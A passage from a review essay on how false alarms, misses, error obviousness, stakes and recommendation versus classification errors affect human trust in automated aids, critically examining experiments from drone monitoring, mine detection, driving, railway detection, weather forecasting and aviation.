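Performance and use are indirect evidence about trust. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) matched how noticeable false alarms and misses were, and also asked people how much they trusted the aid. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Yamani, one of the researchers, describes the design in a 2025 talk on advanced air mobility (new forms of air transport for people and goods), *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments*. One version of the aid was always right, and three others were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one was prone to false alarms and another to misses.

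Participants filled in the 12-item checklist and Chancey and colleagues' scale, which measures performance, process and purpose as bases of trust. Trust was lower with the unreliable aids than with the perfect one, and the fall was similar for false alarms and misses on all three bases. Over the session, trust grew only among people with the perfect aid. Behaviour did differ by error type. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one.

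If false alarms registered more strongly than misses, people should have trusted the false-alarm-prone aid less. They rated their trust in both aids about equally, which counts against the judgement explanation. Overall trust also can't explain why they treated the two aids' alarms differently. Participants seem to have learned which message to doubt, which is what Lee and See call functional specificity. A questionnaire about "the system" can't detect this, because someone who doubts the alarms but trusts the silence may give the same overall rating as someone who does the opposite.

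According to Yamani's notes, trust partly explained the link between errors and compliance, but not the link between errors and reliance. Chancey and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017. Given the similar trust ratings, trust may explain why people comply less with an unreliable aid than with a perfect one, but it can't easily explain why they comply least when the errors are false alarms.

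Sixty-eight people is a modest number for comparing four versions of an aid, so the experiment could have failed to detect a small difference in trust. Yamani also calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. Both aids may have erred often enough to lower trust about as far as it would go, and a difference might appear with aids that err less often.

### Whether the two results conflict

The X-ray and drone experiments appear to disagree, but their measures only partly overlap. Rice and McCarley reported performance and use of the aid, and inferred their conclusion about cognitive salience from behaviour. Jackson and colleagues measured trust directly and divided use into compliance and reliance. People could use a false-alarm-prone aid less while trusting both aids equally, because trust ratings and behaviour are only partly related. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study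 of how people respond to automated advice, found a correlation of 0.45 between rated trust and compliance, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

The behavioural results can also both be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose people follow 70% of alarms and 90% of all-clears from a false-alarm-prone aid, and 95% of alarms and 80% of all-clears from a miss-prone aid. As in the drone task, compliance is higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance is higher with the false-alarm-prone aid. But if alarms and all-clears are equally common, people follow the false-alarm-prone aid on 80% of trials and the miss-prone aid on 87.5%. An experimenter who measured only total use would conclude that false alarms do more harm.

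The two studies disagree about the cause. Rice and McCarley's explanation depends on false alarms weighing more heavily in people's minds than equally visible misses. Jackson and colleagues found no sign of that in the ratings, and their behavioural results have a simpler explanation, which is that people respond to how often each message is right.

### Ratings when errors are hard to see

Two studies at Dalhousie University also held reliability constant and varied the false alarm rate. In both, students searched sonar images of the seabed for mines while an automated aid drew a box around anything suspicious.

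Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, gave 70 people the same aid at two settings, for 100 images each. Half of the images contained a mine, and the aid was right on 83% of all images at both settings. The predictive values below follow from the error counts.

| Setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Misses (50 images with a mine) | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
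|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| High false alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Trust ratings did not differ between the two settings. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use, and this group trusted the aid more than the others did in both settings.

We can infer little from this result about how people judge errors they notice. The participants were novices who received no feedback during these trials, and Knocton and colleagues point out that novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a hit or a miss for a correct rejection. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, the opposite of the "cry wolf" effect, which suggests that they believed many of the false alarms. The two settings also differed by only six false alarms and six misses in 100 images.

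The second Dalhousie experiment, from 2023, made the contrast between the error rates larger and added a human adviser. Fifty people judged 340 images each. For half of them, the aid raised false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other half the two rates were reversed. The human adviser posed as a fellow participant in the next room but was working with the researchers, who had programmed the advice in advance. Participants rated their trust before the main task and after each of three blocks.

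Trust in the aid fell over the session in both groups, and the false alarm rate had no detectable effect on the level of trust or how quickly it fell. However, participants whose aid mostly missed mines trusted the human adviser more, and their confidence in their own ability grew, while it stayed flat in the other group. The researchers suggest that these participants saw the adviser, or themselves, find mines that the aid had not marked. If so, they credited the adviser or themselves for the finds without losing extra trust in the aid. The effect on trust in the adviser only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049), so it needs to be replicated.

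This experiment also gave no feedback in its main trials. Its null result is better evidence than Knocton and colleagues' because the two aids differed far more and trust fell steadily, which suggests that people noticed some of the errors. But each group had only about 25 people, and the researchers had explained how the aid recognised mine-like objects, which may have helped participants excuse its false alarms.

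### Professional screeners, drivers and review readers

Trained operators are more likely to spot an aid's errors. The largest experiment here, by Huegli and colleagues, tested 112 airport screeners, of whom 99 were analysed and 95 rated their trust. Depending on the version of the scanner, its wrong alarms were all ordinary false alarms, all miscues, or half of each. Mean trust was 2.86, 3.02 and 3.04 respectively on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference.

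That result helps compare false alarms with miscues, but it can't show whether false alarms lower trust more than misses do, because all three versions missed the same 16 of 64 bombs. Behaviour did vary, and screeners complied least with wrong alarms when every wrong alarm was a miscue, perhaps because these bags contained a real gun or knife that they could mark instead of the framed object.

The low ratings may reflect the scanner's misses. Screeners detected at least 90% of all bombs on average, so even if they caught every bomb the scanner flagged, they must also have noticed about ten of the 16 it missed. Huegli and colleagues note that trust was lower than in an earlier study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, which used the same questionnaire with an aid that made false alarms and miscues but no misses. They suggest that screeners based their trust mainly on how well the scanner detected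 bombs. If so, misses can greatly lower trust among people who notice them, but a comparison between two studies with different tasks can only suggest this.

A driving experiment seems to go further, with higher trust in "false alarm events" than in "miss events". In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle Collaboration*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 30 people ride in a simulated automated car that approached a foggy junction. The car displayed a message and a suggested action on every trial, so neither kind of error was silent.

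Those labels describe the situation at the junction, not whether the system made an error. The car's advice was correct in many of these events, including all of them for the third of participants whose system was fully reliable. The paper also defines a false alarm event as one with no pedestrian at the junction, but then describes the car braking for a pedestrian or hitting one in such events. Until this contradiction is resolved, the direction of the result is uncertain, and the result shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

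*When Errors Cut Both Ways* (Su, 2026) is the one recent study whose results lean towards false alarms lowering trust ratings more than misses. Fifty-one people sorted 36 restaurant reviews into genuine and deceptive with help from an AI system that was wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. For some participants the system only missed deceptive reviews, while for others it also flagged genuine ones. Trust fell further when the system made both kinds of error, and the gap widened as errors became more common, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Each of the six groups had only eight or nine people.

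The study's main problem is that no group saw only false alarms, and a larger sample would not fix that. A system that only misses things is always right when it flags a review, so its users can fully depend on one of its messages. Once the system makes both errors, they can't fully depend on either. A bigger fall in trust could reflect that loss of certainty rather than false alarms being worse.

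### Reliance as the weak point

If false alarms don't lower trust more than misses do, something else must explain why they sometimes reduce reliance as well as compliance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) return to a suggestion from the earlier digit search in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*. The suggestion is that reliance itself is fragile because people are especially afraid of missing something.

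In another experiment, 72 students did the same kind of search but saw each grid for only one second. They could then answer or give up two points to see the grid for three more seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The balanced aid had positive and negative predictive values of 0.8. The false-alarm-prone aid had a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a negative predictive value of 0.8, and the miss-prone aid had values of 0.8 and 0.6. Half of the students were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, whose cues were red and green and labelled "target" and "no target". The others were told that they were sorting tissue with a decision aid, whose cues were two shades of blue labelled "tissue A" and "tissue B".

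The cancer version showed the familiar asymmetry, in which students with the false-alarm-prone aid often re-checked both kinds of cue, while students with the miss-prone aid re-checked mainly the all-clears. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid re-checked much less in the tissue version. The framing made no such difference with the other two aids.

The balanced aid provides the most direct evidence. Its two cues were equally accurate, and the penalty for a second look was the same after either. A second look that always revealed the right answer would gain a student two points on average over copying the cue, whichever cue had appeared. Students nevertheless re-checked "no target" cues more often. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as support for the idea that reliance is fragile. Another explanation is that a student who has spotted a 3 can be sure of it, but a student who hasn't spotted one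 in a single second can't be sure that there is none. That would lead students to re-check "no target" cues more often even if they had no special fear of misses.

The effect of the framing is also uncertain, because each group had only about 12 people and the test of whether the asymmetry depended on risk was not significant. The two versions also differed in wording as well as in risk, since "tissue A" is a more neutral label than "target". Rice and McCarley's neutral messages had also reduced the difference between false alarms and misses, so the labels may explain part of the effect here.

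### What the evidence supports

The best-supported finding on trust ratings is that false alarms and misses both lower them compared with an error-free aid. No experiment discussed here shows that false alarms lower ratings more than misses when reliability is equal. Jackson and colleagues provide the strongest test because they made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and they found that both lowered ratings by similar amounts. The two mine detection studies had consistent results, but their participants may have overlooked many of the errors. Each study had only 50 to 70 people, so a small difference is still possible, though a large one is unlikely.

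The kind of error clearly affects behaviour even when false alarms and misses are equally visible, with false alarms mainly reducing compliance and misses mainly reducing reliance. Rice and McCarley found that equally visible false alarms did more harm overall, but Bartlett and McCarley could not repeat the result, so the question remains open. Greater visibility probably explains some of the extra damage that false alarms do in ordinary alarm tasks, but none of these experiments compared errors with matched and unmatched visibility in the same task, so the size of its effect is still unknown.

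## When do the stakes, the obviousness or the cause of an error matter more than its type?

How obvious an error is, how much harm it does and what caused it sometimes matter more to people than whether it was a false alarm or a miss. An aid can miss something in plain sight or something hardly anyone would have found, and the miss can be harmless or fatal. The same error can also come from unpredictable events or a faulty calculation. Experiments that compare false alarms with misses usually treat all misses as equal.

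### Errors that a person would not have made

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on easy ones too. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more, than people who had seen it err only on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

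People therefore also lost trust in the aid on the trials where they most needed help. They seem to have reasoned that if the aid fails at something they can do, it will surely fail at something they can't.

This reasoning is sound if the same things are difficult for people and machines. Suppose, for example, that half of all aids are good and half are poor. Good aids are right on 99% of easy trials and 80% of difficult ones, while poor aids are right on 80% and 50%. Before seeing any errors, a user should expect an aid to be right on 65% of difficult trials. An error on an easy trial is 20 times as likely to come from a poor aid as from a good one (20% against 1%), so it should lower that expectation to about 51%. An error on a difficult trial is only 2.5 times as likely to come from a poor aid as from a good one (50% against 20%), so it should lower the expectation only to about 59%.

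How difficult humans find a task is often a poor guide to whether an AI will get it right. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux use the term "human projection" for the assumption that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do. They used maths tasks on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult humans found them. People still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict which tasks it would get right, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many of its results. Projection can cause too much trust as well as too little, since someone who sees an AI solve a difficult problem may wrongly assume that it can solve easy ones.

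Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. According to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), the chatbot's uninformative answers reduced trust and engagement more when they were less like what a person might have said, although these answers were no less informative than the others. People may therefore mind an error because it looks strange, even if it wasn't especially easy to avoid.

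### Easy and hard errors by generative AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks also do more damage when the system is a generative AI tool. Their 577 US adults first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a written prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. Depending on the participant, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and these were either the simplest (as few as three boxes in a row) or the most complex (up to seven boxes and a complication such as a fork).

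Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each diagram on which it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so the bids measure dependence.

More errors lowered the mean bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The fall was small compared with the change in the tool. If it kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by six. In Lee and See's terms, trust had poor resolution. (Participants now had to write their own prompts, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about themselves.)

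The mean bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The gap was no larger when the tool made several errors instead of one.

Beliefs did shift slightly. Before and after the task, participants answered questions about how useful they expected AI to be, such as whether it made them more productive. Easy errors lowered these expectations more than hard ones did (*p* = 0.036), but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a *p* value of about 0.07.

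The older finding therefore did not hold for behaviour, and held only weakly for beliefs. In earlier work cited by Anthis and colleagues, Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that people believed a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy, and Raux and Dreyfuss found something similar.

Differences in study design may explain part of the conflict. Madhavan and colleagues found the damage on difficult trials, whereas the main result for the diagram tool is an average over bids on simple, moderately complex and complex diagrams. People who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Still, if easy errors had made people doubt the tool on all diagrams, and hard errors had made them doubt it only on complex ones, the average should have been lower after easy errors than after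 hard ones.

The tool's weakness was also unusually easy to learn. The ten diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, either easiest or hardest first, so the failures came together at one end. Participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they had less need to guess its overall quality from the kind of error it made. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unfamiliar weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are. For example, people use calculators without hesitation, even though they are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation.

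The older finding did hold for one group, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In that group, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who follow AI more closely may already know that it can fail at simple things, and so may find such failures less alarming. But the result needs replication, because it comes from an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons, although Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

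### People near the railway tracks

In the diagram experiment, a failure cost everyone the same amount of money. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) studied errors that differed in how obvious they were and how much harm they could do. Each of three experiments had 33 participants, who watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. A red ellipse covered each person the simulated AI had detected. Participants saw the original image beside the marked one and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. These ratings measure perceived performance, which is related to trust but not the same.

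The first experiment compared plausible misses with implausible ones. In a plausible miss, the person was small, partly hidden, low in contrast or in an unusual posture. In an implausible miss, the person was in plain view. The mean rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 after plausible misses and 53.9 after implausible ones. Plausible misses therefore lowered the mean rating by about 29 points, and implausible ones lowered it by a further 12. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the AI's rating was only about 70.

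That pattern matches what Madhavan and colleagues found, but obviousness may not be the only cause. People who are hard to see tend to be far away, so the train has more time to brake. They also tend to appear early in a sequence, before the train has come close. A plausible miss therefore often meant the AI was slow to detect someone, while an implausible miss often meant it had detected someone and then lost track of them. Müller acknowledges both problems.

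The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, in which the AI wrongly marked an object such as a safety vest or a poster of a person. False alarms received a mean rating of 78.8 and misses 65.3, which appears to reverse the common claim that false alarms do more harm. But the ratings depended heavily on where the missed person or marked object was.

| Position | Distance from train | Miss | False alarm |
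|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | Under 40 m | 38.3 | – |
| In the train's path | 40–80 m | 53.4 | – |
| In the train's path | Over 80 m | 56.6 | – |
| Outside the path | Under 40 m | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside the path | 40–80 m | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside the path | Over 80 m | 80.1 | 81.8 |

Too few false alarms involved objects in the train's path to compare them with misses there. Outside the path, participants rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only when the person was close to the train. At greater distances, they rated the two errors almost the same. The lower ratings for misses therefore seem to depend on how dangerous the particular miss was.

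The person's position relative to the train had the largest effect in the study, even though an instruction video had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only job was to detect people. In the first experiment, participants' ratings averaged 36.3 when the AI missed someone on the track just ahead and 81.9 when it missed someone far away and outside the train's path, a gap of about 45 points. The gap was about 40 points in the other two experiments.

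Müller suggests that participants were really judging how well the AI would prevent collisions. That is reasonable when deciding whether to put the system on a train. Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's goals, and a user who wants to avoid killing anyone should mind a miss on the track more than one on a distant platform. But it is a mistake to judge the detector's ability this way. The AI did not know where the track was, so missing a person there is no stronger evidence of poor ability than missing an equally visible person elsewhere.

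The same concern about danger led some participants to want certain false alarms. Several marked the AI down for not highlighting a dangerous object, such as a pram on the track, even though highlighting it would have been an error under the instructions. Some said the AI should treat a pram as a person because it might contain one.

A false alarm lowered ratings less when the AI had also missed a person in the same sequence. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the mean rating by 6.4 points, from 71.5 to 65.1. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone had lowered it by about 16 points. (Müller's figure of 21.2 is measured from a perfect score of 100 rather than from the error-free AI's rating of 95.1.)

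### Misses that lead to crashes

The railway participants judged an AI they did not have to use. In driving simulators, people depend on the system while they do something else, and a miss can make them crash. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for such an experiment. Drivers would look for the letter Q among many Os while a semi-autonomous car drove itself and warned them of stopped vehicles ahead. They would gain a point for each Q and lose five whenever the emergency brake came on, and the best performers would earn a $35 bonus. A driver who didn't notice that the car had missed an obstacle could therefore lose the bonus.

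Zhao and colleagues predicted that misses would lower trust more than false alarms. They also predicted that both errors would lower trust more on straight roads than on curvy ones, because drivers would expect more of the car when its task looked easy. This second prediction is much the same idea as the easy-error effect.

*Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 80 people each drove once on a straight road and once on a curvy one. In 12 events, the car made no errors, four false alarms, four misses, or two of each. Trust at the end of the drive was significantly lower after misses than after false alarms, as the team had predicted.

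The evidence for this is weaker than the very small *p* values make it appear. The main test treats the 160 drives as if each came from a different person, which overstates the certainty of the result. The paper also gives no average trust ratings, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The role of risk is even less clear. Zhao and colleagues state in their abstract that risky roads strengthen the effects of errors, the opposite of what they had predicted. But they report no test of whether the effect of errors differed between the two roads. They show only that drivers felt more at risk on curvy roads and that people who felt more at risk trusted the car less. Both findings could be true even if a miss reduced trust equally on both roads.

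Li and colleagues also attribute their driving results to the danger of a miss, and several of their participants said in interviews that hitting a pedestrian seemed too severe. One participant said that braking for no reason could also cause a crash if another car was close behind. Mean trust was 3.57 out of 5 in "false alarm events" and 3.46 in "miss events", but both labels also cover trials without any error. In the group whose car never made a mistake, the gap was 0.09, almost as large as the overall gap of 0.11, so most of the difference can't be a reaction to errors.

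The overall difference may not be significant either. Li and colleagues report it as significant, with an *F* value of 2.844, but they report the same *F* value with a *p* value of 0.092 for the effect of the reliability message's wording. At least one of the two results must contain a misprint. Participants followed the car's suggestions about equally often in both kinds of event (77% and 75%).

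That leaves one driving experiment with a clear result, which agrees with Müller's. Both suggest that misses lower people's opinion of a system more than false alarms do when a miss threatens someone's life. But danger alone can't be enough, because a miss could also lead to a collision in Jackson and colleagues' drone task, where misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts. Perhaps drivers cared more because they were inside the simulated vehicle, though neither study tested this.

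### A noisy world or a faulty calculation

An automated weather forecaster can be wrong because the weather is unpredictable or because its program has a fault. An error caused by unpredictable weather should be easier to forgive, since a better program might have made the same forecast. A miscalculation is more like an error on an easy task, because anyone who read the data correctly would have avoided it, and the fault is likely to cause more errors.

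*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) compared the two in separate experiments with 208 and 163 students. The students decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. The forecasts came from invented weather services and led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Every student judged ten forecasts with raw data and ten without. The data were symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm.

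The experiments differed only in what the raw data showed when a forecast was wrong. In the first, the data supported the forecast, so the error looked like bad luck. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so a careful reader could see that the service had miscalculated.

Short found no significant difference between the experiments in how much students trusted each forecast, either before their decision or after they learned the outcome. Students also followed the forecasts about equally often across experiments. Only the trust rating at the end of each block of ten forecasts differed, and it was lower in the miscalculation experiment (*p* = 0.04).

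This may not show that people punish miscalculation more, because Short did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, the fall in final trust tended to appear in blocks without raw data, although this tendency was not significant. In those blocks, students in both experiments saw the same forecasts and outcomes, and they could not have learned from the screen why a forecast was wrong.

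The lack of a difference on most measures doesn't show the cause is unimportant either, because many students probably never recognised it. Several said the raw data confused them. The symbols were also imprecise. Two signs of heavy snow out of four could mean anything from four to six inches, so it was unclear whether to close the school. In the miscalculation experiment, students made no more correct decisions with the data than without it.

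In the miscalculation experiment, students followed the forecasts less often when they could see the raw data, mainly when the service was only 70% reliable. Yet they rated their trust in the forecasts higher when the data was visible. Short suggests that they may have trusted the data more and the forecast less. If so, a single rating of trust in the service combined these two opposite reactions.

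## Is a wrong recommendation punished more than a wrong classification?

In Short's experiment, weather services forecast snow and students decided whether to close the school. A service could also have advised them to close it. Wrong advice might reduce trust in a service more than a wrong forecast does. Some experiments have found that wrong advice harms performance more than wrong information, but no published experiment appears to compare how much trust people lose after each error when the aids are equally reliable and the errors have equally serious consequences.

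### The stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that a machine can take over human work at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It can do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, for instance, it may list several options or propose only one.

A classification error is a mistake in analysing information, and a recommendation error is a mistake in choosing what to do about it. Suppose an aircraft is flying through cloud. Its sensors record the temperature and airspeed, and a computer analyses these readings and displays "ice on the wing", which is a classification. The computer then chooses an action and displays "descend now", which is a recommendation. If the autopilot descends without waiting for the pilot, the system also carries out the action.

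The same two messages can contain either error, both or neither, depending on the facts.

| The facts | "Ice on the wing" | "Descend now" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice on the wing, warmer air below | Right | Right |
| No ice | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ice on the wing, mountains just below | Right | Wrong |
| Ice on the tail, warmer air below | Wrong | Right |

The display affects what a pilot can learn from an error. "Descend now" is bad advice if there is no ice, and also if there are mountains below, so a pilot who sees only that message can't tell whether the classification or the recommendation was wrong. A pilot who sees only "ice on the wing" would find no fault with the system when the ice is real and the problem is the mountains.

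Good advice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the computer estimates a 10% chance of ice, a needless descent does 1 unit of harm, and staying in icy air does 20. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for descending and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for staying. "Descend now" is therefore sound advice even though nine out of ten such descents will be needless, whereas the classification "Ice on the wing" would be false nine times out of ten. People who judge a decision by how it turned out, a habit called outcome bias, would count most of this sound advice as errors. An experimenter studying recommendation errors has to decide whether sound advice that turns out badly counts as an error.

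### Reasons to expect a difference

A recommendation on its own doesn't show the evidence behind it. A pilot who reads "ice on the wing" can look at the wing, but a pilot who reads "descend now" first has to work out what problem the computer has diagnosed. If the advice then fails, the pilot has seen no evidence that would excuse the error.

A wrong recommendation also leads to harm more directly than a wrong classification. After a wrong classification, the pilot still has to choose what to do, and may choose well for other reasons. A wrong recommendation does damage if the pilot simply follows it, as a pilot short of time may do. The pilot may also blame the aid more for a wrong recommendation, because someone who chose the action can see the bad result as partly their own doing, while someone who followed an instruction can blame the aid entirely.

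There is a good case that a wrong classification is punished more. A wrong "descend now" may cause one unnecessary descent, and a pilot who understands the situation can climb again. But a pilot who believes the ice is on the wing when it is on the tail may get several later decisions wrong, including the most important one, how to recover from a stall. Wing and tail icing require nearly opposite control movements in a stall. A classification is also a claim about facts, so it can be plainly false, whereas a designer can often defend failed advice as a reasonable response to risk.

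Missing evidence could even help preserve trust in an aid, because users may find it hard to recognise wrong advice without the readings that contradict it. It is unclear from these arguments which type of error should reduce trust more.

### Wrong status and wrong commands

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) is the best-known comparison. In it, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which showed what was wrong, and nine had a command display, which showed what to do. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays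 may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

These results measure performance, not trust. They may even suggest that pilots trusted the commands highly, since a wrong command does harm only if the pilot follows it. The larger loss in performance could mean that pilots followed wrong commands more often than they acted on wrong status information, or that each wrong command they followed did more harm. Neither would show that they trusted the command display less afterwards. Evidence of lost trust would have to come from trust ratings or from later approaches, where pilots who distrusted the display should benefit less from correct commands and be harmed less by wrong ones.

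Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007, in a simulated command-and-control task. Eighteen people decided which of their units should engage which enemy targets. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others proposed decisions in different forms. When the aids were right 80% of the time, the decision aids' errors reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than the information aid's errors did. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, errors from both kinds reduced accuracy.

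The dependence on reliability suggests that people check advice less before accepting it when it is usually right. The rare wrong recommendation would then be more harmful because people trusted the aid. Rovira and colleagues collected trust ratings, but their main result is about accuracy. It doesn't establish how much trust fell after a wrong recommendation compared with wrong information.

*Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, from the research group catlab (2016), reports a later experiment that Rovira worked on. Aids that did more of the work helped more when they were right and did more harm when they proposed a wrong course of action. The harm was greatest among people with lower working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. These people also tended to trust automation more. They may have been harmed more because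 they trusted the aid, or because they found it harder to work out the answer themselves. The trust result compares people rather than types of error, so it can't show which error lowers trust more.

A follow-up to the icing study came closer to measuring trust. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw continually updated information on its confidence level. Pilots with the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

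An estimate of the aid's accuracy is closer to trust than the number of stalls is, because it is a belief about the aid. But the two groups differed in what they knew about the aid's confidence, not in whether it gave wrong information or wrong advice. The result does weaken the argument above that a recommendation leaves little room for correction, because pilots can sometimes undo a bad response. That argument holds only if the person has no reason to doubt the recommendation or no time to change course.

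### Misclassifications that come with a warning

Classification errors also vary in their effects. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a model less harshly when it fails on something outside its task. The 130 online participants supervised a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, they had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures and change any wrong label to "cat", "dog" or "other". They started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

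In every round, both groups saw five wrong labels, each marked as low-confidence by a yellow border. One group's errors were cats labelled as dogs or dogs labelled as cats, and the other's were squirrels and other small mammals labelled as cats or dogs. Participants knew that the model could classify only cats and dogs. The groups therefore differed only in whether the model should have been able to label those pictures correctly.

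Harris and colleagues expected higher ratings when the errors were on other animals. The first three ratings below use a five-point scale, and the last uses a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.14 | 3.38 | 0.127 |
| Purpose | 3.81 | 3.85 | 0.728 |
| Process | 2.85 | 3.18 | 0.039 |
| Willingness to depend on the model | 3.51 | 3.60 | 0.729 |

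Only the process rating differed significantly, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. The rating also measures little of what people usually mean by trust, because its questions are about whether it is clear how the model reaches its decisions. People who saw a squirrel labelled as a dog could easily explain the error, since the model had no other label to give. People who saw a cat labelled as a dog had to guess at the reason, and in their written answers some blamed the lighting, the angle or the breed.

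The kind of misclassification may still affect perceived performance. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and the observed difference in the performance rating was 0.27. A true difference of that size would usually go undetected with 130 people. Each person also saw only one version of the model, so nobody could compare the two.

Behaviour also differed, but only partly as Harris and colleagues had predicted. They expected people to correct errors on other animals more quickly and more accurately than errors on cats and dogs. Participants were slightly quicker (9.1 seconds against 9.6) but corrected fewer of the five errors per round (4.25 against 4.57). Harris and colleagues suggest that the more predictable errors may have made people complacent, but warn that the difference in performance was small and could be due to chance.

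### Wrong features behind a right label

Analysis can have several steps, and a system can fail at one of them and still reach the right conclusion. A concept bottleneck model lets people see when this happens. It first detects features that people can understand, such as a white throat or a striped chest, and then uses them to choose a label. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such models with 705 people, who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one study and sorted pictures of birds into two species of sparrow in another.

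One group of participants had no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw which of six features the model had detected, and a fourth could change the features and see whether the label changed. Each person judged ten items, and the model labelled eight of them correctly. Participants never learned whether they or the model had been right.

In both studies, average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups that had help from the model, but people who had changed at least one feature were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could do better than a novice. Changing features may have exposed the model's mistakes, or people who already doubted the model may have been more likely to change features.

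The email study offers some support for the idea that missing evidence makes errors harder to catch. When the model's label was wrong, participants who saw only the label classified 55% of emails correctly, while those who could also see the model's features, but not change them, classified 68% correctly. The bird study found no significant difference of this kind.

In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues also tested whether people rejected a correct label more often when more of the features were wrong. Two of the researchers first checked every feature by hand and found between zero and two errors per picture.

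Among people who could not change the features, each additional wrong feature multiplied the odds of giving the correct answer by 0.72. This group was right on 90% of the pictures that the model labelled correctly, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.72 gives about 6.5 to 1, or 87%, so the effect was small. It was also not significant by itself (*p* = 0.415). Among people who could change the features, the odds rose slightly with each error, but this effect was not significant either. The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.042).

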